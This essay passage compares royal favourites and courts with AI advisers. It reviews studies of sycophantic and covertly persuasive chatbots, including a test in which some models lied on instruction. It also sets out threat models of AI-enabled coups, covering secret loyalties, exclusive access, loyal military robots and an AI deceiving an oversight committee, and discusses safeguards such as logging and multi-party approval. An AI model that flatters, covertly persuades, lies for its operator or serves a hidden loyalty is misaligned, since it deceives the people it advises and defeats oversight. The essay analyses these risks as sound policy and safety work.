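Flattery can also mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them with a chatbot's help. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people would guess that they had to go up by two. A chatbot that then offers 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm that guess, even though those numbers fit both rules. Of the people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary version also made people more confident. A minister could mislead his king in the same way, without lying, by showing him only the villages where a new tax was working.

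That experiment took about five minutes, and the chatbot may have chosen similar numbers because of how it interpreted the guessing game. A much broader experiment had a more encouraging result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans a variety of decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, which raised 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it.

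In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, a flattering chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. If it had pushed them further in the directions they already favoured, they would have ended up further apart. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the result, 82% got the direction wrong. The chatbot probably brought people together because it also told them things they didn't know, and because they had learned to discount its praise. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it more flattering, it brought people together less, but it did not drive them apart.

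The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a candid one, so their experiment shows the harm flattery does. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot at all, and even a flattering chatbot may provide useful information. The first comparison fits a ruler who replaces a candid human adviser with a flattering AI, and the second fits one who previously consulted nobody.

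Knowing about the flattery seems to help only partly. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users who knew that a chatbot might flatter them were much less likely to become convinced of something false than those who didn't, but flattery still usually misled them more often than ordinary errors did.

The evidence on whether models are becoming more sycophantic is mildly reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment. They measured only first replies, though, and a model could become more agreeable as a conversation goes on. Their participants also enjoyed the extra-flattering version less, so companies may gain little by making their models more flattering. But a powerful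 person can get a model that the market would not produce, as Grok's praise of Musk suggests.

### Presidents who need loyalty

Better training might reduce flattery, but Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, thinks the leader's position is another obstacle. He bases his argument on two books about American presidents, *The Divider*, on Donald Trump's first term, and *Original Sin*, on the concealment of Joe Biden's decline. He thinks both books are biased, but in different enough ways that the points on which they agree are worth taking seriously.

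Some people around a president want him to fail, perhaps to help another faction, so he has to watch for sabotage and discourage disloyalty. He also had to win many contests in a row to get the job, which took luck and trust in himself when others doubted him. When an aide tells him that a policy is failing and the facts are unclear, he can't easily tell whether the aide is right, mistaken or working for someone else. He therefore tends to reward loyalty more than candour. An honest AI might arouse the same suspicion, particularly if its developer had supported his opponent.

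Roger also argues that political work often seems to require lying. A journalist may ask an aide whether he knew that the president was too old, or whether he privately agrees with a policy, and the loyal answer may be false. If a model specification forbade all lies, politicians might find the AI useless as a spokesman, but if it allowed lies told out of loyalty, the president would have to wonder when the AI was lying to him. Roger concludes that a good specification for such an adviser could be hard to write, especially if the AI also had to answer journalists' questions. He expects the problem to be worse in autocracies.

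He also tried a quick test on six models. He told each model that a company was worth 10 million, instructed the model to tell users 100 million, and then asked what the company was worth. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o lied, Claude Opus 3 and GPT-5 told the truth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the question. He ran the test only once, newer models have replaced all six, and a false valuation is much cruder than a political cover-up. At most, the test suggests that developers had not settled on one policy.

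A government could avoid part of the problem by using one AI for private advice and another for the press, but it would still have to worry about records. An official who warned a president in private can deny it later, whereas an AI's warning might be kept in a log that a court could demand, so a cautious president might prefer not to ask. Roger's argument also seems weaker for leaders whose position is safe, since they can risk candour for the same reason that a secure king could risk having an able minister.

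### Autocrats who get their own errors back

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could mislead dictators about what their subjects thought. Many people at the time expected AI to give dictators this information without the risks of elections or a free press. They wrote that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). If hiring software in a democracy discriminates against a racial group, members of the group can notice, protest and sometimes get it changed. Software in an autocracy is probably at least as biased, but people are afraid to complain, so the leaders may never find out.

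The Chinese soul-stealing scare of 1768 shows how such an error could grow. Officials tortured prisoners into naming sorcerers because the emperor suspected a plot. If he had trained a model on the confessions, it would have predicted more sorcerers where officials had tortured the most people. He would have searched those places harder and obtained more confessions to train the next model. The model's predictions would also have looked more objective than a governor's letter.

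The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese company's software for detecting politically sensitive posts. He asked whether machine learning lets a government learn what the public wants while still suppressing dissent. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), he found that it does not, roughly because repression makes people hide their opinions, which leaves the software less to learn from.

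Software that looks for dissidents has another weakness, which *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls a calibration dilemma. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million are plotting against the government. A sensitive setting catches 900 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else, which gives almost 10,000 innocent people new reasons to hate the regime. A stricter setting flags only about 1,000 innocent people but misses half the plotters.

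But an autocrat may not need an accurate picture. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that AI strengthens autocracies by helping them weaken the independent groups that hold leaders to account. If people can't organise, a ruler can be badly wrong about what they think and still keep power. Farrell and colleagues don't really answer this, because their argument is mainly about the quality of a ruler's decisions, and a regime can make terrible decisions for decades and stay in power, as Mao's did.

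The technology has also changed since the essay came out in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. Governments then mostly used software trained on narrow sets of their own data. Today's models are trained on text from around the world, including foreign newspapers and histories of earlier famines. China requires AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", but its leaders could keep an uncensored model for themselves, much as the Yongzheng emperor kept his private letters. That model might help them see why a grain target was unrealistic, but it would still have little information about opinions that nobody had dared to write down.

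### AI that sorts letters and summarises papers

Governments already use AI for some of a gatekeeper's work. In January 2025 Britain announced a set of tools for civil servants called Humphrey, after the official in the television comedy *Yes Minister* who controls what his minister finds out. One, Redbox, summarised policy documents and helped to prepare briefings. Another, Consult, sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. It was first used live on about 2,000 replies to a Scottish government consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the British government reported that its results were nearly identical to those of human officials. The *Guardian* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions used AI to read more than 20,000 letters a day and pick out the people who most urgently needed help.

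The man from Norfolk with his petition might have welcomed the last of these. A vulnerable person whose letter would have waited weeks may get a reply sooner. But someone who describes a desperate situation in an unusual way could end up at the bottom of the pile, as people did with Arlington, and would have even less chance of finding out why.

Several tests have examined what AI summaries leave out or change:

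- In early 2024 Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, used Meta's Llama 2 to summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved gave its summaries 47% of the available marks and gave human summaries 81%. The AI often missed nuance and context.
- Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared thousands of AI summaries of scientific papers with the originals in 2025. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to draw broader conclusions than the research supported, often because they dropped its qualifications. Asking for accuracy made this worse.
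- Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took real notes about older people in the care of an English council, changed only the person's sex, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma mentioned disability and complex needs more often for men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

These models are all old now, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But any summary has to leave something out, so even a very capable model needs a rule for deciding what matters. Rickman's test is the most worrying for a ruler because each summary looked reasonable by itself, and the pattern appeared only when he compared many pairs.

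If every ministry used the same model, they would all share its blind spots. A warning sent to both the treasury and the navy would no longer have two independent chances of reaching the ruler, because a model that treated it as unimportant could drop it in both places. These mistakes would matter most in a crisis. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) considers AI's part in a state's decision to use force, where leaving out a doubt about the evidence could lead to many deaths.

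### Open and hidden persuasion

So far this section has assumed that the AI has no aim of its own. But a developer, a foreign government or a faction might also use it to change a ruler's mind, and AI can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 written conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by about 13.

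The AI's main advantage was the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which speakers were making things up.

The AI also raised more money. It got people to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than they gave after an unrelated chat, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity got about 7 pence more. But when the researchers asked people about their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen to about 2 points and the human persuaders' effect had practically vanished.

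Covert persuasion worked much less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. With some of them, it secretly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

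The chatbot could rarely make its case without looking suspicious. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news to encourage such talk. Rarity explains only part of the difference, because users who did hear the arguments still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. A typical hidden argument took up 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so it could not present many facts. Timing mattered too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people had seen the hidden arguments weeks earlier. Users also noticed some bias and became less willing to recommend the chatbot.

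A head of government would give a hidden persuader far more openings, since many of his questions to his AI would be about policy. The AI could also argue at length without looking strange, because he had asked for its opinion. It would need to hide only whose interests it was serving. Lerma did much the same when he openly recommended policies to Philip III without dwelling on how they benefited his family. Neither experiment tested an AI that argues openly while hiding its loyalty, which may be the most dangerous combination for a ruler.

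Hackenburg and colleagues add that persuasive AI could give its suppliers power even if everyone had equal access, because suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. If two ministers used the same model to prepare for a debate before the president, its supplier could favour one just by making the model refuse to help the other.

### Whether leaders would listen

AI advisers may be about as influential as today's technical experts. Generals and epidemiologists often know far more than the politicians they advise, and may exaggerate the threats in their own fields. Politicians sometimes trust them too much and sometimes ignore them. This causes harm, but democracies have survived it. On this view, a biased AI would pose the same problem as a biased expert, and a minister who disliked its advice could ask someone else.

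The comparison works best while leaders can still follow the arguments. An epidemiologist advises on epidemics, but an AI might advise the president on everything, summarise his papers and draft his replies. Each good result would give him another reason to trust it. If events moved too fast for him to understand, he might accept its recommendations because it had usually been right, even if it had no special talent for persuasion.

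Human experts have limited influence partly because their opponents get to speak too. A president who doubted his AI could hear from its critics directly. If he was busy, he might instead ask the AI to summarise their objections, and believe he had heard both sides when he had heard the critics only through the AI.

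## What happens to power when a ruler no longer needs a court

However much a president relied on an AI for advice, he would still need people to carry out his decisions. Monarchs needed others for nearly everything, including reporting from the provinces, collecting taxes, judging lawsuits and fighting wars. Duindam (2009), in *Dynastic Centres in Europe and Asia*, observes that all rulers needed loyal agents but could not easily keep them loyal. Many dynasties began with conquest, but force alone never held a realm together for long, so rulers also had to share out wealth and honours.

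These needs gave nobles and officials leverage. If only one family could raise soldiers in a border province, a king who dismissed that family might lose the province. This is largely why rulers were at the centre of their courts but not always in control. Even strong rulers usually followed their councillors' advice, and most depended on it more as they aged. In 1717 the Kangxi emperor, who had reigned in China for more than fifty years, told his officials that he often felt he was losing his vitality under the daily load of decisions.

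Rulers often tried to escape this dependence by employing people who had no power of their own. Duindam lists clerics, eunuchs, foreigners and, in the Ottoman empire, slaves whom the sultans raised above the old families of frontier warriors. This worked for a while, but within two or three generations the new servants tended to become a semi-hereditary elite, and the ruler had to start again. An AI workforce would have no children to place in office, so it might be the kind of servant these rulers wanted.

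### How a ruler behaves as he needs fewer supporters

Selectorate theory is a formal account of how leaders stay in power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system with two numbers. The selectorate, *S*, is the number of people who have a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate. In a dictatorship it might be the senior officers or the members of the ruling party, and the coalition might be a dozen of them.

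A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as jobs, monopolies and bribes, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law. Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs 10 supporters, he can give each of them $100, which they prefer to the public good. If he needs 100, he can give each only $10, so they prefer the public good. Supporters prefer private goods whenever he needs fewer than 50 of them, and everyone else then goes without the public good.

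Supporters also have to consider how a rival would treat them. He may promise them a great deal, but once in power he can choose other people. In the model, a supporter who defects to him has a probability of *W*/*S* of keeping a place in his coalition.

A simplified version with only private rewards shows how much this matters. Suppose the rival offers his whole first-year budget, *R*, to the *W* people who help him, and that people value each year at a fraction *d* of the year before. The present ruler pays each supporter *g* a year. A supporter stays loyal if

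*g*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *R*/*W* + (*W*/*S*)·*d*·*g*/(1 − *d*)

The left side is the value of staying. The right side is the rival's bribe plus the chance of a place in his later coalition. The smallest share of the budget that will keep supporters loyal is therefore

*W*·*g*/*R* = (1 − *d*)/(1 − *d*·*W*/*S*)

When *d* is 0.8, a ruler who needs 500 people out of 1,000 has to spend 33% of his budget on them. If he needs only 10, he can spend 20% and keep the rest.

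The model doesn't cover a ruler who needs nobody, but its logic implies that he would not have to pay supporters or provide public goods, and that a rival would have no supporters to bribe away from him. He could spend the whole budget on hospitals or on prisons, so what everyone else received would depend on what he happened to want.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical assessment of the theory, questions whether its two numbers are much use in dictatorships where formal rules for transferring power don't exist or don't matter. Nobody could have said how many nobles Louis XIV needed, for example. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than the exact figures. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they rule, but that coalition size matters more.

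### The argument about AI-enabled coups

The fullest argument that AI could bring *W* close to zero is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. The paper describes three ways such systems could remove this check.

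One possibility is that AI systems loyal to a single leader replace officials and soldiers. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because many people would want the systems to follow the law instead. But a head of state is often the legal commander of the armed forces, so he could plausibly insist that military robots obey him. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war, a government might deploy the robots before anyone had settled that question.

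Another is secret loyalty, in which an AI covertly works for someone other than the institution it appears to serve. Forethought thinks the heads of AI projects would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI had replaced most of the employees who might notice. If AI systems then built their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and it could eventually reach governments and armies. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to give a leading model a secret loyalty without being detected. Detection methods should improve too, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

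The last is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. The number of leading AI projects could fall because training costs keep rising, because AI that improves AI turns a small lead into a large one, or because a government merges the projects. Access could also narrow inside each project. A company has good safety reasons to keep dangerous abilities from most of its staff, but its chief executive or the president might demand an exception for himself.

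These dangers reinforce one another. A president with sole use of the best AI adviser could ask it how to get AI systems loyal to him into the army. He would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops did not intervene. Forethought also describes how someone might hack military robots, secretly build a private force, or use AI to dismantle a democracy by more familiar political means.

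After winning, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him, and he would have a strong motive to do so because they might depose him. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional removals of authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008.

The historical premise of the argument is sound, since courts show how much rulers needed other people. AI would also continue a trend that Duindam notes in *Rulers and Elites in Global History*, where ruling elites' instruments of control have been growing stronger throughout the modern age. The rest of the argument depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, and Forethought illustrates it with invented scenarios. Human soldiers also don't always prevent seizures of power, since more than 200 coups succeeded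 between 1950 and 2010. But a leader with an army of obedient robots wouldn't have to win soldiers over beforehand and keep them satisfied afterwards, as the leaders of those coups did.

### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar has also described a slower route, in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She imagines a United States that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies, so the candidates tend to approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. A few very rich people decide foreign policy and investment.

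Hadshar expects something like this mainly because people would lose the leverage their work gives them. A government can lock a worker up, but it can't take away his ability to work and give it to someone else. Anyone who wants to run Amazon or invade a country needs many people to cooperate, which limits how objectionable the project can be. Today even a billionaire has trouble turning money into work, because people have limited skills, refuse some tasks and get in one another's way in very large organisations. With AI, a rich person could simply pay for more copies. Wealth would then buy power faster, and that power would bring in more wealth. Hadshar also fears that people would not understand what was happening in time to stop it, because events moved too fast or powerful people misled them.

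Governments might also have less reason to help their citizens. Forethought suggests that a state funded by taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' prosperity, as some oil-rich states do. Research on dictators gives this some support. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* argues that the source of a government's revenue helps determine whether it responds to the threat of revolution by providing more public goods or by suppressing freedoms such as the right to assemble.

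Hadshar's route requires no conspiracy or robot army, which makes it easier to believe in one respect. But it assumes that AI does nearly all the work and that voters keep failing to use their votes. Retired people have little labour to withhold, yet politicians court them because they vote. A country of unemployed voters could elect a government that taxed the AI companies heavily, as long as elections were real and voters could tell what was going on. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power.

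### A committee and an ambitious chief executive

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has imagined both a small committee and a single person in control. In one ending of its scenario *AI 2027*, the American government partly nationalises AI and an oversight committee runs it. The head of the leading company is only one of several members. The group thinks this still gives too much power to too few people.

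In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the company's head gives its AI a hidden loyalty to himself before the government sets up a committee to vote on the company's decisions. The committee then relies on an AI that is already on his side. When other members think of seizing power, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Eventually the president keeps the legal authority while the company's head makes the decisions. The scenario compares them to Japan's emperor and shogun. Historically, the shogun distributed offices and rewards and left the emperor to perform rituals out of public view.

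Members of the group put the chance of a company head using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself does not take over first. These numbers are guesses. The scenario also makes four assumptions:

- developers can give an AI the goals they want it to have
- nobody can reliably check which goals it has
- one company has a commanding lead
- the head of that company wants power badly enough to take it

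The AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can inspect the AI's goals, the company's head can't tell whether it is loyal to him or using him. He would depend on it as Philip III depended on Lerma, except that Philip could dismiss Lerma. In the scenario he also needs a few submissive employees to give him access to the company's systems. If one of them had refused and told the board, the plan might have failed.

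### Whether the court would disappear, shrink or grow

Writers on AI coups say little about the people who would still gather around a dominant AI's controllers. Court history and the economic models suggest three possibilities, though all three are inferences.

The court might disappear because the controllers needed nobody. For this to happen, AI would have to supply information, administration and force, and maintain the machines it ran on. The controllers would also have to be able to confirm its loyalty themselves, because any experts they needed to check it would have a courtier's leverage. Some controllers might keep a court anyway, for company. Its members could amuse and perhaps persuade them, but could not threaten to withhold anything important.

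The court might instead shrink to the people with technical access if AI replaced soldiers and clerks before it replaced the engineers who train and protect it. Under the selectorate formula, even a small group of supporters is expensive to keep loyal when hardly anyone else can do their jobs. A ruler who needs 10 people out of 1,000 can keep them loyal with 20% of his budget. If he needs 10 and only 12 people have the skills, he has to spend 60%, because a rival would almost certainly need the same people. He could train more engineers, but each new one could also betray him.

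The engineers might then capture the system. Shah Abbas I of Persia kept his elites under control, but within forty years of his death in 1629 they were acting openly as kingmakers. Under Suleiman I, who became shah in 1666, a visitor described a "day council" and a "night council". The night council consisted of the women and eunuchs of the inner palace, who undid the decisions their rivals had made during the day. Engineers who could quietly adjust a model after each meeting of its controllers would have much the same power.

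The court might also grow, because outsiders would have nothing left to seek except favour. A nobleman who was tired of Versailles could go home to his estates, but someone with no saleable labour, no useful vote and no rival AI to turn to would have no comparable alternative. In the contest model, worse alternatives draw in more competitors. If each competitor could earn only 0.25 elsewhere, twenty would compete for a prize worth 100, and together they would spend 95. The court would grow only if the controllers had something valuable to give away as they liked and petitioners believed that asking made a difference. Few would petition if a fixed public rule divided the AI's benefits.

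Such a crowd would be much weaker than the French nobility. Louis XIV needed nobles to lead his armies and connect him with the provinces, whereas the controllers would lose nothing if the petitioners left.

The court could shrink to a few indispensable engineers inside while the crowd of petitioners outside grows to millions. This seems the most likely result at first, because it requires only partial automation and controllers who like to keep their discretion. Eliminating the court would require the most from the technology. To see which way things are going, it would help to know how many people can change a leading model without a second person's approval and how much companies spend on lobbying AI developers.

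### A king's death and an AI's permanence

Even when a king firmly controlled his court, his death reopened the contest for power. Kokkonen and Sundell, in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, compare autocracy to an arch with the ruler as its keystone, and democracy to a web of institutions that keeps working when one of them changes hands. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) says the insecurity after a monarch's death ended only when a new one had established himself. Because unrest can also bring a king down, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) reports a test based on natural deaths, covering 28 states over 800 years. Civil war became substantially more likely after these deaths, but the increase was much smaller where the crown passed by inheritance.

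An ageing ruler faced a dilemma. If he named an heir, the heir might overthrow him to avoid waiting. If he didn't, his supporters had little reason to stay loyal, because he could not reward them after his death. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eased both problems. Everyone knew who came next, and the heir was usually young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell compared the fates of 961 European monarchs between 1000 and 1800:

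| Who succeeded | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between ruler and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Elected ruler | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Ruler's brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Rulers were deposed about 0.7 times per 100 years of rule under primogeniture, 4.0 times under election and 6.3 times when brothers inherited. These rates are the share of rulers deposed divided by the average reign, and "deposed" includes murder and death in civil war. Part of the difference may have other causes, because primogeniture spread while European states were becoming more stable anyway. Kokkonen and Sundell adjusted for parliaments, religion and the passage of time, and still concluded that primogeniture made rulers substantially safer.

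The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the right of succession an "artificial eternity of life", and a dominant AI could provide something closer to a real one. Kings could not enforce their wishes after they died. Louis XIV left a will limiting the next regent's power, and the Parlement of Paris, the kingdom's highest court, set it aside the day after his death. An AI could keep applying a ruler's instructions, watch for anyone who tried to change them and train its successors to do the same. Forethought thinks coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely this way. An old ruler's supporters would also have less reason to desert him if they expected the system to keep paying them.

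Ending succession struggles would have benefits. The eleventh-century philosopher al-Ghazali thought that a hundred years of a sultan's tyranny did less harm than one year of the subjects' tyranny over one another. But sultans died, and people who lost out under one ruler could hope for better from the next, as Olivares did when he attached himself to Philip III's heir. A new king could also abandon his father's mistakes. Under a permanent settlement, neither would happen unless someone overthrew it.

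Such a settlement would not automatically be permanent, though. The controllers would still die, and their heirs might quarrel over who could instruct the AI. Developers now replace their models every few months, and each time they can change what the model is for. The settlement would last only if nobody could retrain the system or shut it down, or if everyone who could do so wanted to keep it as it was.

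### Objections and replies

Rival developers are the most obvious obstacle to all this. The leading companies currently overtake one another within weeks, and the AI Futures Project accepts that a takeover would be harder if several teams stayed close in capability. But in its scenario, a lead of only three to six months over American rivals is decisive, because AI does the research and the leading company's systems improve very quickly. The government then shuts down the rival projects and gives their computers to the leader, hoping to stay ahead of China. Competition is a strong safeguard now, but it could disappear quickly if AI research sped up or a government decided that a single project was safer than several.

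Open-weight models are harder to take away, since anyone may already have a copy. But they need computers to run on, and a person who can run ten copies can't compete with a company that can run ten million, even if the models are equally clever. Open-weight models would probably help more against a ruler's control of information. A journalist or a member of parliament could use one to check the official AI's answers without asking its controllers.

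AI also depends on power stations, chip factories and the people who repair them. Most of the best chips come from one company in Taiwan, which buys its most important machines from one company in the Netherlands, so even an American dictator would need foreigners. Forethought replies that robots could eventually do this physical work too. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, although robots would also have to become far more capable. Until then, technicians would have some leverage, but they could use it only by going on strike together, and a ruler with obedient soldiers and good surveillance could arrest strikers one at a time. When AI can replace soldiers therefore seems to matter more than when it can replace technicians.

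The people AI would replace might also refuse to allow it. A general has good reason to object to robots that obey only the president, and so does a judge who would have to approve them. This is probably the best objection as long as such people can still refuse. But the Ottoman sultans extended their system of slave officials gradually over the fifteenth century, and the frontier families still lost their position. A modern army might similarly buy its robots in small batches, each with a sensible justification.

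### Whether Mythos already shows the danger

Some commentators argued in 2026 that Claude Mythos had already fulfilled the prediction of exclusive access. They have a point, because breaking into computers is one of the abilities on Forethought's list, and for a time one private company decided who could use a model that did it better than almost any human. Forethought had also predicted that developers would hold back their most dangerous models for safety reasons.

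But Forethought was worried about abilities that would let a few people overpower a state, and it wrote that all three dangers it described depended on AI far more advanced than the models of 2025. Many organisations had Mythos, including some of Anthropic's competitors, and the American government got the next version switched off by sending a letter. No one could hack a robot army either, because no country has an army made up largely of robots. Forethought even recommends using powerful hacking abilities to secure important systems before releasing those abilities widely, which was the stated purpose of Project Glasswing.

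Mythos is good evidence that dangerous abilities lead to restricted access and let a few executives and officials choose who gets it, but not that such access would let anyone rule a country. The argument over the list of partners may also have drawn attention away from people inside the company. Forethought worries most about senior people who can use the strongest model without restrictions or a record of what they ask. To judge that danger, outsiders would need to know who used Mythos before April and whether anyone was checking how they used it.

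## Rules that limited favourites and what could do the same for AI

An executive who can use his company's strongest model without supervision resembles Lerma alone with Philip III, since in both cases nobody else knows what was asked for. Monarchies tried several ways to limit favourites like Lerma, and the safeguards now proposed for AI roughly resemble some of them. Those safeguards were mostly proposed with banks, armies and computer security in mind, so the parallels with royal courts are inferences, and some are loose.

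### Offices held by several people

The lord treasurer of England controlled the crown's money, and an ambitious treasurer could use it to build a following. A king could prevent this by putting the office "in commission", which meant giving its powers to a board. Charles I did this with the admiralty in 1628, after the death of the lord admiral, Buckingham. Charles II did it with the Treasury in 1667, and the new board tightened control over what other departments spent. England has had no lord treasurer since 1714.

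Boards could be slower than one capable minister, and their members did not stay equal. Robert Walpole led the Treasury board from 1721 to 1742 and dominated the government so thoroughly that historians usually call him the first prime minister. France's First Gentlemen of the Chamber took turns, so no one of them could manage access to the king for years on end, but the man on duty could still favour his friends.

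Forethought proposes shared control for the most dangerous uses of AI. Orders to military AI systems would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, and judges might have a veto. Inside AI companies, nobody could use a model without its safeguards unless several people agreed. More than one person would review all the code used to develop a model, and separate teams would handle different stages of the work, so an engineer could no longer both train a model and test it.

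A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose each official, deciding independently, would approve 10% of wrongful orders and block 10% of proper ones.

| Rule | A wrongful order goes through | A proper order is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two officials must both agree | 1% | 19% |
| Two out of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
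| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27% |

Two out of three looks like a good compromise only if the officials are independent. If one chief executive can dismiss all three, the true figures may be close to those for a single official.

Including someone the leader can't dismiss would therefore help. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes giving the US Congress a say over large government AI systems, loosely modelled on the way the Senate confirms senior officials. It argues that soldiers and civil servants now check a president because their values differ from his, and that an AI workforce might not provide that check.

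Rulers have also divided power to protect themselves. The political scientist James Quinlivan described how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria kept parallel armies and several security agencies that watched one another, a practice called coup-proofing. One proposal would use similar techniques to protect institutions from their own leaders, for instance by having AI systems with different allegiances check each other. Forethought makes a related recommendation, that armed forces should develop military AI with systems from several independent companies.

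In research on coup-proofing, Erica De Bruin found that rival forces make a coup less likely to succeed, but that creating a new force can provoke the existing army into attempting one. Stable democracies have relied more on officers' professional norms and on the belief that elected governments are legitimate. Robots would provide neither safeguard unless somebody trained them to refuse illegal orders.

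### Advice on the record

Historians still argue about how much Lerma decided, largely because he talked to the king alone and wrote little down. Spain's councils, by contrast, sent the king a *consulta*, a paper that set out their advice and often each member's opinion, and he wrote his decision on it. The consultas are a good record of the councils' advice, but they don't show what Lerma told the king afterwards.

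England's Parliament tried to close that gap in the Act of Settlement of 1701. Once the next dynasty took the throne, the privy council would have to handle all the business that properly belonged to it, and councillors would have to sign the resolutions they had advised, so that Parliament would know whom to blame. But a councillor who might be prosecuted for his signature had good reason to say nothing, and real decisions were already moving to the smaller cabinet. Parliament repealed the clause in 1706, before it took effect.

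Korea's Joseon dynasty went much further. Official historians attended the king's meetings and wrote down what people said, and by custom the king could not read their notes. In 1404 King Taejong fell off his horse while hunting and asked his companions not to let the historian find out. The official record includes both the fall and the request. But the custom protected historians only while kings respected it. In 1498 King Yeonsangun learned that one historian's draft contained a passage he considered an insult to his ancestor, and he had the historian executed.

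A company could keep a far more complete record of what people asked its AI to do than a royal court could keep of requests to its ruler. Forethought wants AI projects to log how their own staff use the models, and to review the logs with each person's job in mind. Reviewers would need to look for patterns across requests, because a single request, such as one to find flaws in a program, may reveal very little.

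People with something to hide would look for a model whose use wasn't logged, much as English ministers preferred the cabinet. Logs are therefore reliable only to the extent that copies of the model are controlled. They also contain trade secrets and, in a government, military plans. Britain keeps most cabinet papers closed for twenty years, but a delay that long would make AI logs useless for stopping a coup. Forethought suggests promptly showing trusted outsiders the full details of high-stakes uses and publishing redacted versions.

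### The impeachment of Buckingham

A record of bad advice is of little use unless someone can act on it. In an English impeachment, the House of Commons accused an official and the House of Lords tried him. Parliament revived this procedure in 1621, after more than 150 years without it. Three years later, Buckingham and Prince Charles supported the impeachment of the lord treasurer, the earl of Middlesex. According to the earl of Clarendon's history, James I warned Buckingham that impeachment could later be used against him too.

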